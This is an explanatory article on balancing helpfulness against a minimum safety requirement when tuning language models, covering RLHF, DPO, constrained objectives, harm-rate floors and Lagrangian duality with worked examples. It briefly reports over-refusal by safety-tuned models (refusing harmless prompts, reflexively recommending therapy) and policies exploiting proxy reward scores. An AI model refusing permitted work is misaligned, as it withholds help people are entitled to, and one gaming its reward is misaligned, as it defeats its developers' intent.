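# Weighting performance against safety under a minimum safety requirement, and what safety tuning costs

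## The two objectives and the ways to combine them

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which they call pre-training, and then tune it to work as an assistant. They want the tuned model to give good answers to what people ask and not to help with things that hurt people. Both aims go into the same training, so someone must decide how much each one counts. One way is to set a minimum level of safety and then look for the balance that gives the best performance at that level.

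### How developers tune a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it in three steps. First, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The result serves as the reference model. Next, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, for many such pairs, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to their choices. For a prompt x and a response y, it outputs a number r, the reward. Developers usually relate rewards to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards. That chance is 50% if the rewards are equal and about 88% if that answer's reward is higher by 2.

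In the last step the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model at this stage a policy, π: a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. The algorithm looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

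The second term is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, with β setting the penalty's strength. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps answers varied and keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model learned from. The reward model is accurate only on such text, so a policy that moves too far from it can produce bad answers that score well. It is less clear how much the penalty matters in practice. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set its strength at 0.001 and suspected they could have dropped it altogether. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still starts from the formula that includes it.

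The problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

In words: take the reference model's probability for a response, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale so that everything adds up to one. The rescaling number Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets around this. Rafailov and colleagues solve the formula for r and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone:

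$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here y_w is the answer people preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ is the logistic function. The developer doesn't need a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes current practice as supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the answer. He also calls the learned reward a proxy at best, which is equally true of a learned safety score.

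### Where reward and safety part

Suppose a user asks how to get into a phone whose passcode they have forgotten. Most people who ask this own the phone, and a few have stolen it. A full answer explains the known ways to bypass the lock. A partial answer explains the maker's own recovery route, which requires proof of purchase. The model can also refuse. In this example, each answer has an invented reward r and safety score g, where a higher g means a safer answer, and β is 2.

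| Answer | r | g | Reference model | Tuned on r alone | Tuned on r + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8 | 2 | 50% | 81% | 24% |
| Partial | 6 | 7 | 30% | 18% | 66% |
| Refusal | 1 | 9 | 20% | 1% | 10% |
| *Average reward* | | | 6.0 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| *Average safety* | | | 4.9 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The percentages in the last two columns come from the exact solution above. Tuning on reward alone has the unintended effect of lowering average safety from 4.9 to 3.0. Adding the safety score makes the partial answer the most common one, but it also eliminates the entire gain in reward.

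Real scorers disagree in much the same way. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once, independently, for harmlessness. In the paper's example, a question about how to become a serial killer, the more complete answer wins on helpfulness and loses on harmlessness. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on only one kind of comparison and found that they did much worse than chance on the other kind. A model whose scores were unrelated to the other objective should be right about 50% of the time, so these models tended to prefer the worse answer.

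Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. On pairs where refusing is right, the harmlessness-only scorers chose correctly 98.7% of the time. On pairs where answering is right, they managed 5.8%. Scorers trained on both kinds of data did not simply combine the two skills. Of the items that at least one specialist got right, the mixed scorers also got right about 62% on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. (That is a hard standard: if two specialists disagree about a pair, one of them has to be right.)

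The conflict may well be milder in large models. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 while training reward models, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The two aims also don't always conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova found that harmlessness-only scorers beat helpfulness-only ones on pairs where the worse answer looks helpful but misses the instruction, in one set by 74% to 23%. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the harmlessness-only scorers may just favour the less eager answer, because on ordinary instruction-following pairs they scored below 20% while the helpfulness-only ones scored above 85%.

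When Bai and colleagues put too much pressure on safety early in their project, their policies recommended therapy whenever a user voiced any displeasure. They explain that replying "I can't answer that" is enough for a very good harmlessness score and is easy to learn, while helpfulness is hard to learn. The data made the problem worse because crowdworkers on the harmlessness task picked the *more harmful* of two replies, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but never what a thoughtful reply to a bad request looks like. They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which amounts to changing the balance between the two objectives by hand.

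### A weight or a floor

The last column of the table comes from a weighted sum:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[g] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

with the weight λ at 1. The weight is an exchange rate: at λ = 2, one point of safety is worth two points of reward. It's easy to train with, but hard to choose. Nothing about the number 2 tells a developer how safe the model will turn out, and the same 2 means something else if the safety scorer uses a different scale.

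A constrained problem starts from the outcome:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[g] \ge b$$

Here b is the safety floor, and a policy that meets it is feasible. In the phone example, a weight of 1 gives more safety than a floor of 5 requires. A weight of about 0.7 just meets the floor and brings average reward back up to 6.5. So the two forms can lead to the same model, and the floor determines the weight.

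The two methods value safety differently, though. A weighted sum always gives some value to additional safety, whereas a constraint gives none to safety above the floor and lets no gain in performance make up for falling below it.

Researchers move freely between using a constraint and using a weighted sum. Bai and colleagues observe that harmlessness often acts as a constraint on helpfulness, and then experiment with a weighted loss. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) write their problem as a cap on the safety loss and solve it with a penalty of weight λ. They tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that a better fit to the new task came with a worse fit to the safety data. They used Orca, a general instruction dataset, as a stand-in for safety data, so the results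 are better evidence for the method than for the size of any real trade-off.

### Reading a trade-off with four models

Imagine that a developer has trained four models and scored each from 0 to 100 on performance and on safety.

```
safety
  95 |    D
  90 |
  85 |
  80 |                  B
  75 |           C
  70 |- - - - - - - - - - - - - - -  floor
  65 |
  60 |                         A
     +------------------------------
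          60     70     80     90    performance
```

Model B scores higher than model C on both performance and safety, so B dominates C, and a developer who cares only about these two scores has no reason to choose C. No model dominates A, B or D, and switching from one of these three to another raises one score and lowers the other. Together they form the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither score can rise without the other falling.

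Three candidates remain on the frontier, and the choice among them depends on the safety floor. A floor of 70 rules out A, and B has the highest performance of the rest. Only D meets a floor of 90, and it scores 20 points lower on performance than B. No candidate meets a floor of 97, so the developer has to train a safer model or lower the floor.

A developer can also choose a model by weighting safety. If the total is performance plus λ times safety, A has the highest total for weights below 0.5, B from there to about 1.33, and D above that. If B's performance falls from 80 to 72, B still dominates C, remains on the frontier, and is still the choice under a floor of 70. But no weight selects it, because A has a higher total than B for every weight below 0.9, and D has a higher total than B for every weight above 0.8. Theory is needed to determine whether this can also happen in the training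 problem, where the choice is among all policies instead of four.

### Where the question came from

People worried about what AI safety would require giving up before there were chatbots to measure it on. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, a forum post, credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the popularity of the phrase "alignment tax" to Paul Christiano, two early writers on AI alignment. The encyclopedia entry *Alignment tax* includes in its reading list a 2017 piece by Yudkowsky titled "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). In *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) used the phrase to cover more than development time, applying it to whatever is given up by insisting on aligned systems.

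Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) measured the alignment tax on language models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They defined alignment as being helpful, honest and harmless, and said that the best behaviour would be a compromise between the three. They used a light intervention, a prompt containing 14 example conversations. With this prompt, small models wrote worse Python code, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote somewhat better code. The researchers warned that heavier interventions might still reduce performance.

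A year later Bai and colleagues tried a heavier method, RLHF, and found the same pattern. Small models lost ability on a wide range of tests, while the largest gained on most of them. They also reported a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, which they believed nobody had studied explicitly before. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of performance. The large models kept their general ability, but the tension between answering and refusing remained.

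Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) listed the trade-off between safety and performance as an open problem in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, in a section titled "Safety-Performance Trade-offs Are Poorly Understood". They pointed out that such trade-offs are common in engineering, where a controller built to withstand the worst disturbance performs less well on average. For language models, they found mixed evidence on whether the trade-off is fundamental or a fault of current methods. They avoided the word "tax", partly because it suggests that accepting a loss of performance guarantees alignment.

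### Three kinds of loss

Another problem with the word is that it covers losses that have little to do with one another. Jan Leike, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, separated performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A slightly different split is more useful for choosing a weight.

One loss is lower scores on capability tests. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) use "alignment tax" in this sense in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. As they tuned a 3-billion-parameter model, its reward rose while its translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Their training data mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, so the result doesn't show how much of the decline came from safety.

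Over-refusal means refusing or hedging on harmless requests, and it may occur even when the model has lost no ability. Leike notes that standard benchmarks miss this. One of Leike's examples is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Rivals with fewer safeguards spread more widely, though Leike calls this only a correlation.

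The remaining loss is time and computing. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, OpenAI's first RLHF assistant, cost 5–20% of what it had cost to develop GPT-3, the model underneath. The first round of tuning took about nine months, and later ones about three. Leike also suggests converting lost ability into computing: if a tuned model needs T% more computation per answer to get back to its old score, the tax is T%. Always drawing two answers and keeping the better one is a 100% tax. (Leike puts drawing four answers on a tenth of tasks at 40%. By the same definition it should be 30%, since only three of the four are extra.)

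The apparent loss of performance from a minimum safety requirement depends on how the developer measures performance. On a maths benchmark, a model that refuses every question about locked phones would appear to have lost no performance.

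## Stating the minimum safety requirement

The floor in the phone example applied to average safety. Averages are easy to train with, and Safe RLHF uses one, but a developer who promises a safe model probably doesn't mean safe on average. So before picking the number b, the developer has to decide which measure of safety must stay above it.

### Four forms of the floor

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *L3Ms*, write out three possibilities, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use a fourth:

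$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average floor:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g(x,y)] \ge b \\
\text{floor on every response:}\quad & g(x,y) \ge b \ \text{ for every prompt and every response } \pi \text{ can give} \\
\text{limit on the unsafe rate:}\quad & \mathbb{P}_{\pi}[g(x,y) < b] \le \varepsilon \\
\text{required gain:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g(x,y)] \ge b
\end{aligned}$$

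The averages and probabilities are taken over both prompts and responses. If every response reaches b, the average does too, but an average of at least b doesn't guarantee that any particular response reaches it. Dhillon and colleagues point out that the limit on the unsafe rate is also a floor on an average. If each response scores 1 when it reaches b and 0 when it doesn't, the limit requires an average score of at least 1 − ε. They consider a floor on every response hard to achieve in practice, especially when the developer doesn't know what prompts will arrive, and work with averages instead.

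Here is what each form does to the phone example, where an answer is unsafe if it scores below 5. The percentages again come from the exact solution.

| Requirement | Full answer (g = 2) | Partial (g = 7) | Refusal (g = 9) | Average reward | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 5 | 41% | 53% | 6% | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Gain of 1.1 over the reference model | 24% | 66% | 10% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
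| At most 10% of responses unsafe | 10% | 85% | 5% | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Every response at least 5 | 0% | 95% | 5% | 5.7 | 7.1 |

With an average floor of 5, the model still gives the unsafe answer 41% of the time. The two middle rows have the same average reward, but the required gain produces more than twice as many unsafe answers and twice as many refusals. This is because replacing a partial answer with a refusal raises the average, even though both are acceptable, but doesn't help meet a limit on the unsafe rate.

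### Absolute levels and required gains

For a fixed safety scorer, the average floor and the required gain are the same requirement in different units. To convert, subtract the reference model's average:

$$b_{\text{gain}} = b_{\text{absolute}} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g(x,y)]$$

The reference model in the phone example averages 4.9, so an absolute floor of 5 is a required gain of only 0.1.

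The two forms come apart when the scorer changes. Only differences between scores matter in the Bradley–Terry model, so if someone adds an amount f(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, all the predicted choices stay the same, and comparison data can't show which version is right. Huang and colleagues prefer the required gain partly for this reason. Both models answer the same prompts, so the shift adds the same average amount to each and cancels:

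$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] + \mathbb{E}[f]\big) - \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] + \mathbb{E}[f]\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]$$

With an absolute floor, though, adding a constant to every score can change which models pass. Adding 3 to every score in the phone example raises the untuned reference model from 4.9 to 7.9, so it passes a floor of 5 that it previously failed. A floor on every response and a limit on the unsafe rate have the same problem, since both need a fixed cutoff between safe and unsafe.

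A relative requirement is only as good as its reference model. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) tuned models on data that was half harmful, while limiting how much worse they could get on safety examples than the starting model. They gave each model 700 harmful prompts and used a classifier to flag harmful responses. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model tuned to classify sentiment, the flagged share was 35% before tuning and 34% after. Without the limit, it rose to 55%. The limit worked just as well for Llama-3.1-8B, but the flagged share was 79% before tuning and 78% after, which few developers would accept as a minimum level of safety.

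### How very safe answers offset harmful ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the main fault of a floor on average safety "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers two prompts, and a safety score below 0 means an answer is unsafe. One answer scores 10 and the other −5. The average is 2.5, so the model passes a floor of 0 although half its answers are unsafe. A model can also offset harmful answers by being stricter than necessary elsewhere, which makes it both less helpful and less safe.

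A limit on the average loss of safety can allow rare failures even when safe answers earn no extra credit. Entesari and Fazlyab prove this with a construction in which most examples get no worse and a few get much worse. If the average loss may be at most 0.5, almost a tenth of the examples can lose more than 5 each, but no more than a tenth can, because a larger share would push the average over the limit. The limit therefore loosely restricts how often severe failures happen, as long as good results can't count as negative losses. If they can, a high enough score on one answer can offset any number of bad ones.

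Peng and colleagues tested a floor on average safety by applying Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, an early open assistant built on Llama 2. They used three sets of prompts, on which the model's average safety started below, close to or above the floor, and repeated each run five times. Near the end of training, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe. On the prompts where the model started above the floor, nearly half its responses were unsafe before training, and training did not improve safety. This is to be expected, because the model already met the requirement and training could focus on improving helpfulness.

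*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) provides a second measurement. The reference model had an average safety score of about 0, and 55% of its responses were safe. Training it with Safe RLHF and a minimum average score of 10 raised that share to 93%. A developer can therefore reduce offsetting by requiring a higher average, but can't tell in advance from the number 10 that 93% of responses will be safe.

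### Counting only the violations

The remedy in Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method of Peng and colleagues, is to stop giving credit for safety above the floor. For each response it computes the shortfall, which is b − g if the response is below the floor and 0 otherwise. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - g(x,y),\,0)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

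In the phone example with b = 5, the full answer has a shortfall of 3, while the partial answer and the refusal both have 0. No shortfall is negative, so the average is zero only if every shortfall is zero. The minimum safety requirement on every response can therefore be written as a condition on one average, which ordinary reinforcement learning can handle.

In each training step, the algorithm splits the batch into safe and unsafe responses. It uses the safe ones to train the model only for more reward, and the unsafe ones to train it for a mix of reward and safety, in which safety counts λ times as much. The penalty λ grows with the average shortfall and never goes down, though the developer caps it. Peng and colleagues don't regard λ as an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, because the usual theory requires a policy that does better than the constraint demands, and no policy can have an average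 shortfall below zero.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models, using an existing cost model to judge safety:

| | Safe responses | Average safety | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 44% | −6.2 | |
| with Safe RLHF | 91% | 12.5 | −0.7 |
| with RePO | 96% | 13.9 | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before | 42% | −7.5 | |
| with Safe RLHF | 77% | 6.9 | −1.2 |
| with RePO | 91% | 12.4 | +0.2 |

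The most informative rows are those for Alpaca, where the two tuned models have similar average safety but the unsafe share is 9.4% with Safe RLHF and 3.9% with RePO. The cost model that produced these figures also guided the training, which favors both methods. On a different set of prompts, with GPT-4o as judge, the safe shares were lower but in the same order, at 51% with Safe RLHF and 72% with RePO. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca was an already released model, not one trained under matching settings. The test prompts also come from safety datasets, so the gains in reward are weak evidence of how RePO affects ordinary requests.

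Starting from a limit on the unsafe rate leads to almost the same method. A count of violations jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat elsewhere, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Entesari and Fazlyab replace the jump with a ramp that never lies below it, so a model that meets the limit on the ramp also meets the limit on the count. They allow at most 5% of safety examples to drop by more than 0.1 in log-probability. At their settings, the ramp equals ten times each example's drop, with improvements counted as zero. In effect, they cap the average drop at 0.005, which would be exceeded if more than 5% of the examples dropped by over 0.1.

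Chittepu and colleagues take a middle course and compare the whole spread of safety scores with the reference model's: the worst responses with the worst, the median with the median, and so on. The developer can put more weight on the worst responses. When the researchers used a measure that counts only the worst tail, 97% of responses were safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF, but the reward model rated the answers less helpful. The constraint adds up improvements without subtracting losses elsewhere in the spread, so its guarantee holds only if no part of the spread gets worse. The researchers report that these losses typically shrink towards zero as training converges.

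### The objection to a floor on every response

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also penalize only violations, but they apply the penalty when *average* safety falls below the minimum, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. They argue, in one sentence and without an experiment, that enforcing the minimum on every sample would need a worst-case constraint over all possible responses, "leading to brittle max-violation optimization". This criticism is not quite fair to RePO, which lowers the average shortfall and never searches for the single worst response.

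A better version of the objection is that the scorer can make mistakes. A minimum on every response rules out any answer the scorer wrongly rates below it, however useful the answer is, whereas with a minimum on the average score, one misjudged answer only shifts the average slightly.

In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) work directly with the strict safety requirement and provide some evidence on how much performance is lost by enforcing it. The exact solution removes every unsafe response and reweights the rest by reward, as in the last row of the phone table. This requires the reference model to give safe responses at least a minimum probability on every prompt, which they consider a mild condition because a refusal is always available. They train on pairs of answers labelled for safety. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the preference, and if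 both are unsafe, they drop the pair. Then they run DPO, with an optional extra margin between safe and unsafe answers.

Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. All of SafeDPO's responses to the unsafe prompts were harmless, compared with 84.5% for Safe RLHF. But SafeDPO fully or partly refused 31 of the harmless prompts (12.4%), while Safe RLHF refused 8 (3.2%). Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the strict constraint, which seems plausible, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

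For most uses, a limit on the unsafe rate seems to best express what a developer wants. With it, a refusal on one prompt can't offset harm on another, and some scoring errors are tolerable. A floor on every response makes more sense for a narrow class of severe harms, where preventing harm is worth a few extra refusals.

### From a score to a harm rate

A learned safety score has no natural unit, so a floor of 5 means nothing until someone ties it to something observable. The cost model in Safe RLHF does have a meaningful zero, at least by design. Annotators label each response safe or unsafe in addition to comparing pairs, and the training treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary response that scores 0. The model's implied chance that a person would call a response unsafe is then

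$$\mathbb{P}(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{g}}$$

The chance of harm is 50% at a score of 0, 12% at 2, 0.7% at 5 and about 0.005% at 10. Going from 5 to 10 barely changes it, but in an average score those 5 extra points offset an answer at −5, which is almost certainly unsafe. Averaging the chances of harm instead of the scores gives the expected harm rate, which is about 50% in the two-prompt example. No floor on average scores would have revealed this.

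That only works if the chances are accurate, and Pandit and colleagues argue that they aren't. A prompt with k responses has k labels but k(k−1)/2 comparisons, so five responses give 5 labels and 10 comparisons. The comparisons can outweigh the labels and cause a safe answer to be classified as unsafe just because the others are safer. The researchers also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to sensitive words. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, the model classified the advice to call a locksmith as unsafe.

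They trained a replacement scorer on safe and unsafe labels alone and tried both scorers on a Safe RLHF model's responses to 1,000 prompts. The older scorer passed 94 responses, although human experts confirmed at least 714 as safe. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, however, a Safe RLHF cost model passed 91% of a Safe RLHF model's answers. The two experiments used different prompts, which seems to matter a great deal. The choice of judge also matters. Kim and colleagues report that about 97% of a SafeDPO model's responses were safe according to a cost model, 100% according to GPT-4 and 94% according to human annotators.

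The sensible way to set the cut-off is to have people label a sample of the model's responses, find what share they call unsafe at each level of the score, and put the cut-off where that share is acceptable. Any cut-off is partly a convention. Entesari and Fazlyab call a response harmful if the classifier's highest probability for any kind of harm is above 0.4, and a different cut-off would give different harm rates for the same models. Their 5% limit in training applies to safety examples on which the model gets noticeably worse, not to harmful responses, so it can coexist with a harm rate of 34% or 78%.

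A developer who knows the scorer's largest possible error can compensate by setting a stricter risk limit. *Safety Game* (2025) proves that tightening the limit by twice that error keeps the true risk within the original limit. The factor is two because risk there is a difference between two estimated scores, and each may be off by up to that error. Chance variation in the sample is a separate problem, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) handles with a statistical test after training.

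A harm rate also needs a stated denominator, such as all responses or only responses to dangerous prompts. Suppose 2% of prompts ask for something dangerous. A limit of 1% on all responses would let the model help with half of the dangerous prompts, so a separate limit for those prompts is more informative. The risk also grows with the length of a conversation. *TRACE* (2026) bounds the chance of at least one unsafe response by the sum of the chances at each turn. At 1% per response, a 20-turn conversation has up to a 20% chance of containing an unsafe response, or about 18% if the turns are independent. A developer who cares about whole conversations should set the limit per conversation.

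### Several kinds of harm

Good results on one kind of harm can also offset bad results on another. Suppose 95% of the test prompts concern insults and 5% concern weapons, and that the model responds safely to 99% of the former and 60% of the latter. Its overall safe share is 97%, even though it responds unsafely to 40% of the weapons prompts. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in models trained with a single safety score, which look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a minority of harm categories. Its method sets a separate constraint for each category and adapts the safety margin to that category.

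The mathematics extends easily to several requirements at once. Dhillon and colleagues allow a different floor for each property, and Huang and colleagues allow a different required gain for each, with one weight per constraint. A developer can then be strict about weapons and more relaxed about rude language. The limits can also cover things other than harm. *MultiRisk* (2025) sets separate thresholds for two safety risks and a measure of the model's uncertainty, and replaces the answer with a refusal if any of the three scores is too high.

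More floors require more labelled data, because estimating the harm rate for a rare category takes enough examples from that category. Adding floors also leaves fewer policies to choose from, and a model might be able to meet each floor separately but not all of them at once.

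## When a weight that meets the floor exists

In the earlier example, when model B's performance dropped from 80 to 72, it stayed on the Pareto frontier and was still the choice under a floor of 70, but no weight selected it. If this could happen in training, a developer might choose a sensible floor and find no weight that leads to the same choice. It can't happen for an idealised model that can give any response any probability, as long as some policy exceeds the floor.

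The reason is that the developer can also mix models. If the developer sends each prompt to model D with probability 4/7 and to model A otherwise, average safety is 80, the same as B's, and average performance is 72.9, slightly above B's 72. B looked efficient only because the list of candidates left out mixtures. Such a mixture is itself a policy, since a language model already picks its responses at random.

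### Why a single weight is enough

Let J(π) be the quantity that ordinary tuning maximises, and let P(b) be its highest value among policies that meet the floor:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad P(b) = \max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \;\text{ subject to }\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] \ge b$$

The maximum runs over all policies, whether or not a real network could represent them. The weighted version, called the Lagrangian, adds λ points for each point of safety above the floor and subtracts λ for each point below it. Its highest value at a given weight is the dual function D:

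$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - b\big), \qquad D(\lambda) = \max_{\pi} L(\pi,\lambda)$$

This is the weighted sum from before, apart from the constant λb, which has no influence on which policy wins.

Every weight gives an upper bound on the optimal value of the constrained problem, P(b). If a policy meets the floor, the added term is zero or positive, so L is at least J, and therefore D(λ) is at least P(b). The best weight gives the lowest upper bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and P(b).

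The gap is zero because of the shape of P(b) when plotted against the floor. The curve never rises, because a higher floor only rules policies out. It is also concave, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it. For example, a mixture that follows the best policy for a floor of 2 half the time and the best policy for a floor of 6 the other half has average safety of at least 4 and an average reward halfway between theirs. Because the KL penalty is convex, the mixture's penalty is at most halfway between theirs. P(4) is therefore at least the average of P(2) and P(6).

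At any point inside its range, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Call the slope of the line at b minus λ\*. A policy with average safety s then satisfies

$$J(\pi) \;\le\; P(s) \;\le\; P(b) - \lambda^*(s-b)$$

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ\*) ≤ P(b) for every policy, so D(λ\*) is at most P(b). D(λ\*) is also at least P(b), so the two are equal and the gap is zero.

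Strict feasibility keeps λ\* finite. If b is the highest average safety that any policy can reach, the curve ends at b, and the line touching it there may be vertical. If some policy π̃ exceeds the floor by an amount ρ, the curve continues past b, and putting π̃ into the inequality above gives

$$\lambda^* \;\le\; \frac{P(b) - J(\tilde{\pi})}{\rho}$$

The weight may have to be larger when there is less room above the floor. The requirement that there be some room is Slater's condition, which *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) states in the same form, with an explicit slack ρ.

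For a fixed weight, maximising L is ordinary RLHF with r + λg as the reward, so the exact solution carries over:

$$\pi_{\lambda}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_{\lambda}(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) + \lambda\, g(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the only maximiser. The best policy that meets the floor also maximises L at λ\*, because its J equals P(b) and no policy can make L at λ\* larger than P(b). So it must be the policy in the formula with λ = λ\*. The extra term λ\*(E[g] − b) must then be zero, so either the best policy meets the floor exactly, or the weight is zero because tuning on reward alone was already safe enough.

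Huang and colleagues show that the dual function has an explicit formula too:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda\,(g(x,y)-b)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reduces a search over policies to minimising D over one number, the weight λ. The slope of D at λ is the average safety of π_λ minus the floor, so the model just meets the floor at the weight where D is lowest. The slope changes at a rate equal to the variance of the safety score among the model's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance can't be negative, so a larger weight never lowers average safety.

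The weight is unique unless, for every prompt, all responses have the same safety score. With several floors, Huang and colleagues need the stronger condition that no combination of the safety scores depends only on the prompt. For example, if a weapons score and a violence score always rise and fall together, only their combined weight matters, so many pairs of weights produce the same policy.

The formula uses the same λ for every prompt, so a floor on average safety makes the model trade reward for safety at the same rate on all of them. The model ends up safest on the prompts where being safe means giving up the least reward.

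### One example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a full answer with reward 2 and safety −1, a partial answer with reward 1 and safety 0, and a refusal with reward 0 and safety 1. The reference model's probabilities for these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively. β is 1, and the floor on average safety is 0.

Average safety is 0 when the full answer and the refusal are equally likely, so

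$$0.5\,e^{2-\lambda} = 0.2\,e^{\lambda} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2.5 \approx 1.458$$

| Weight λ | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Average reward | Average safety | Upper bound D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 17% | 4% | 1.74 | −0.74 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.30 | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1.458 | 34% | 32% | 34% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.03 |
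| 4 | 0.6% | 7% | 93% | 0.08 | 0.92 | 2.47 |

The lowest upper bound is 0.93, at the weight that just meets the floor. The policy at that weight has an average reward of 1.00 and a KL penalty of 0.07, so its J is also 0.93, which is the highest J possible for any policy that meets the floor.

Meeting the floor lowers average reward by 0.74 compared with tuning on reward alone. Reward and safety add up to 1 for every response here, so any gain in safety lowers reward by the same amount. For the same reason, a weight of 1 (second row) gives all three responses the same combined score, and tuning returns the reference model.

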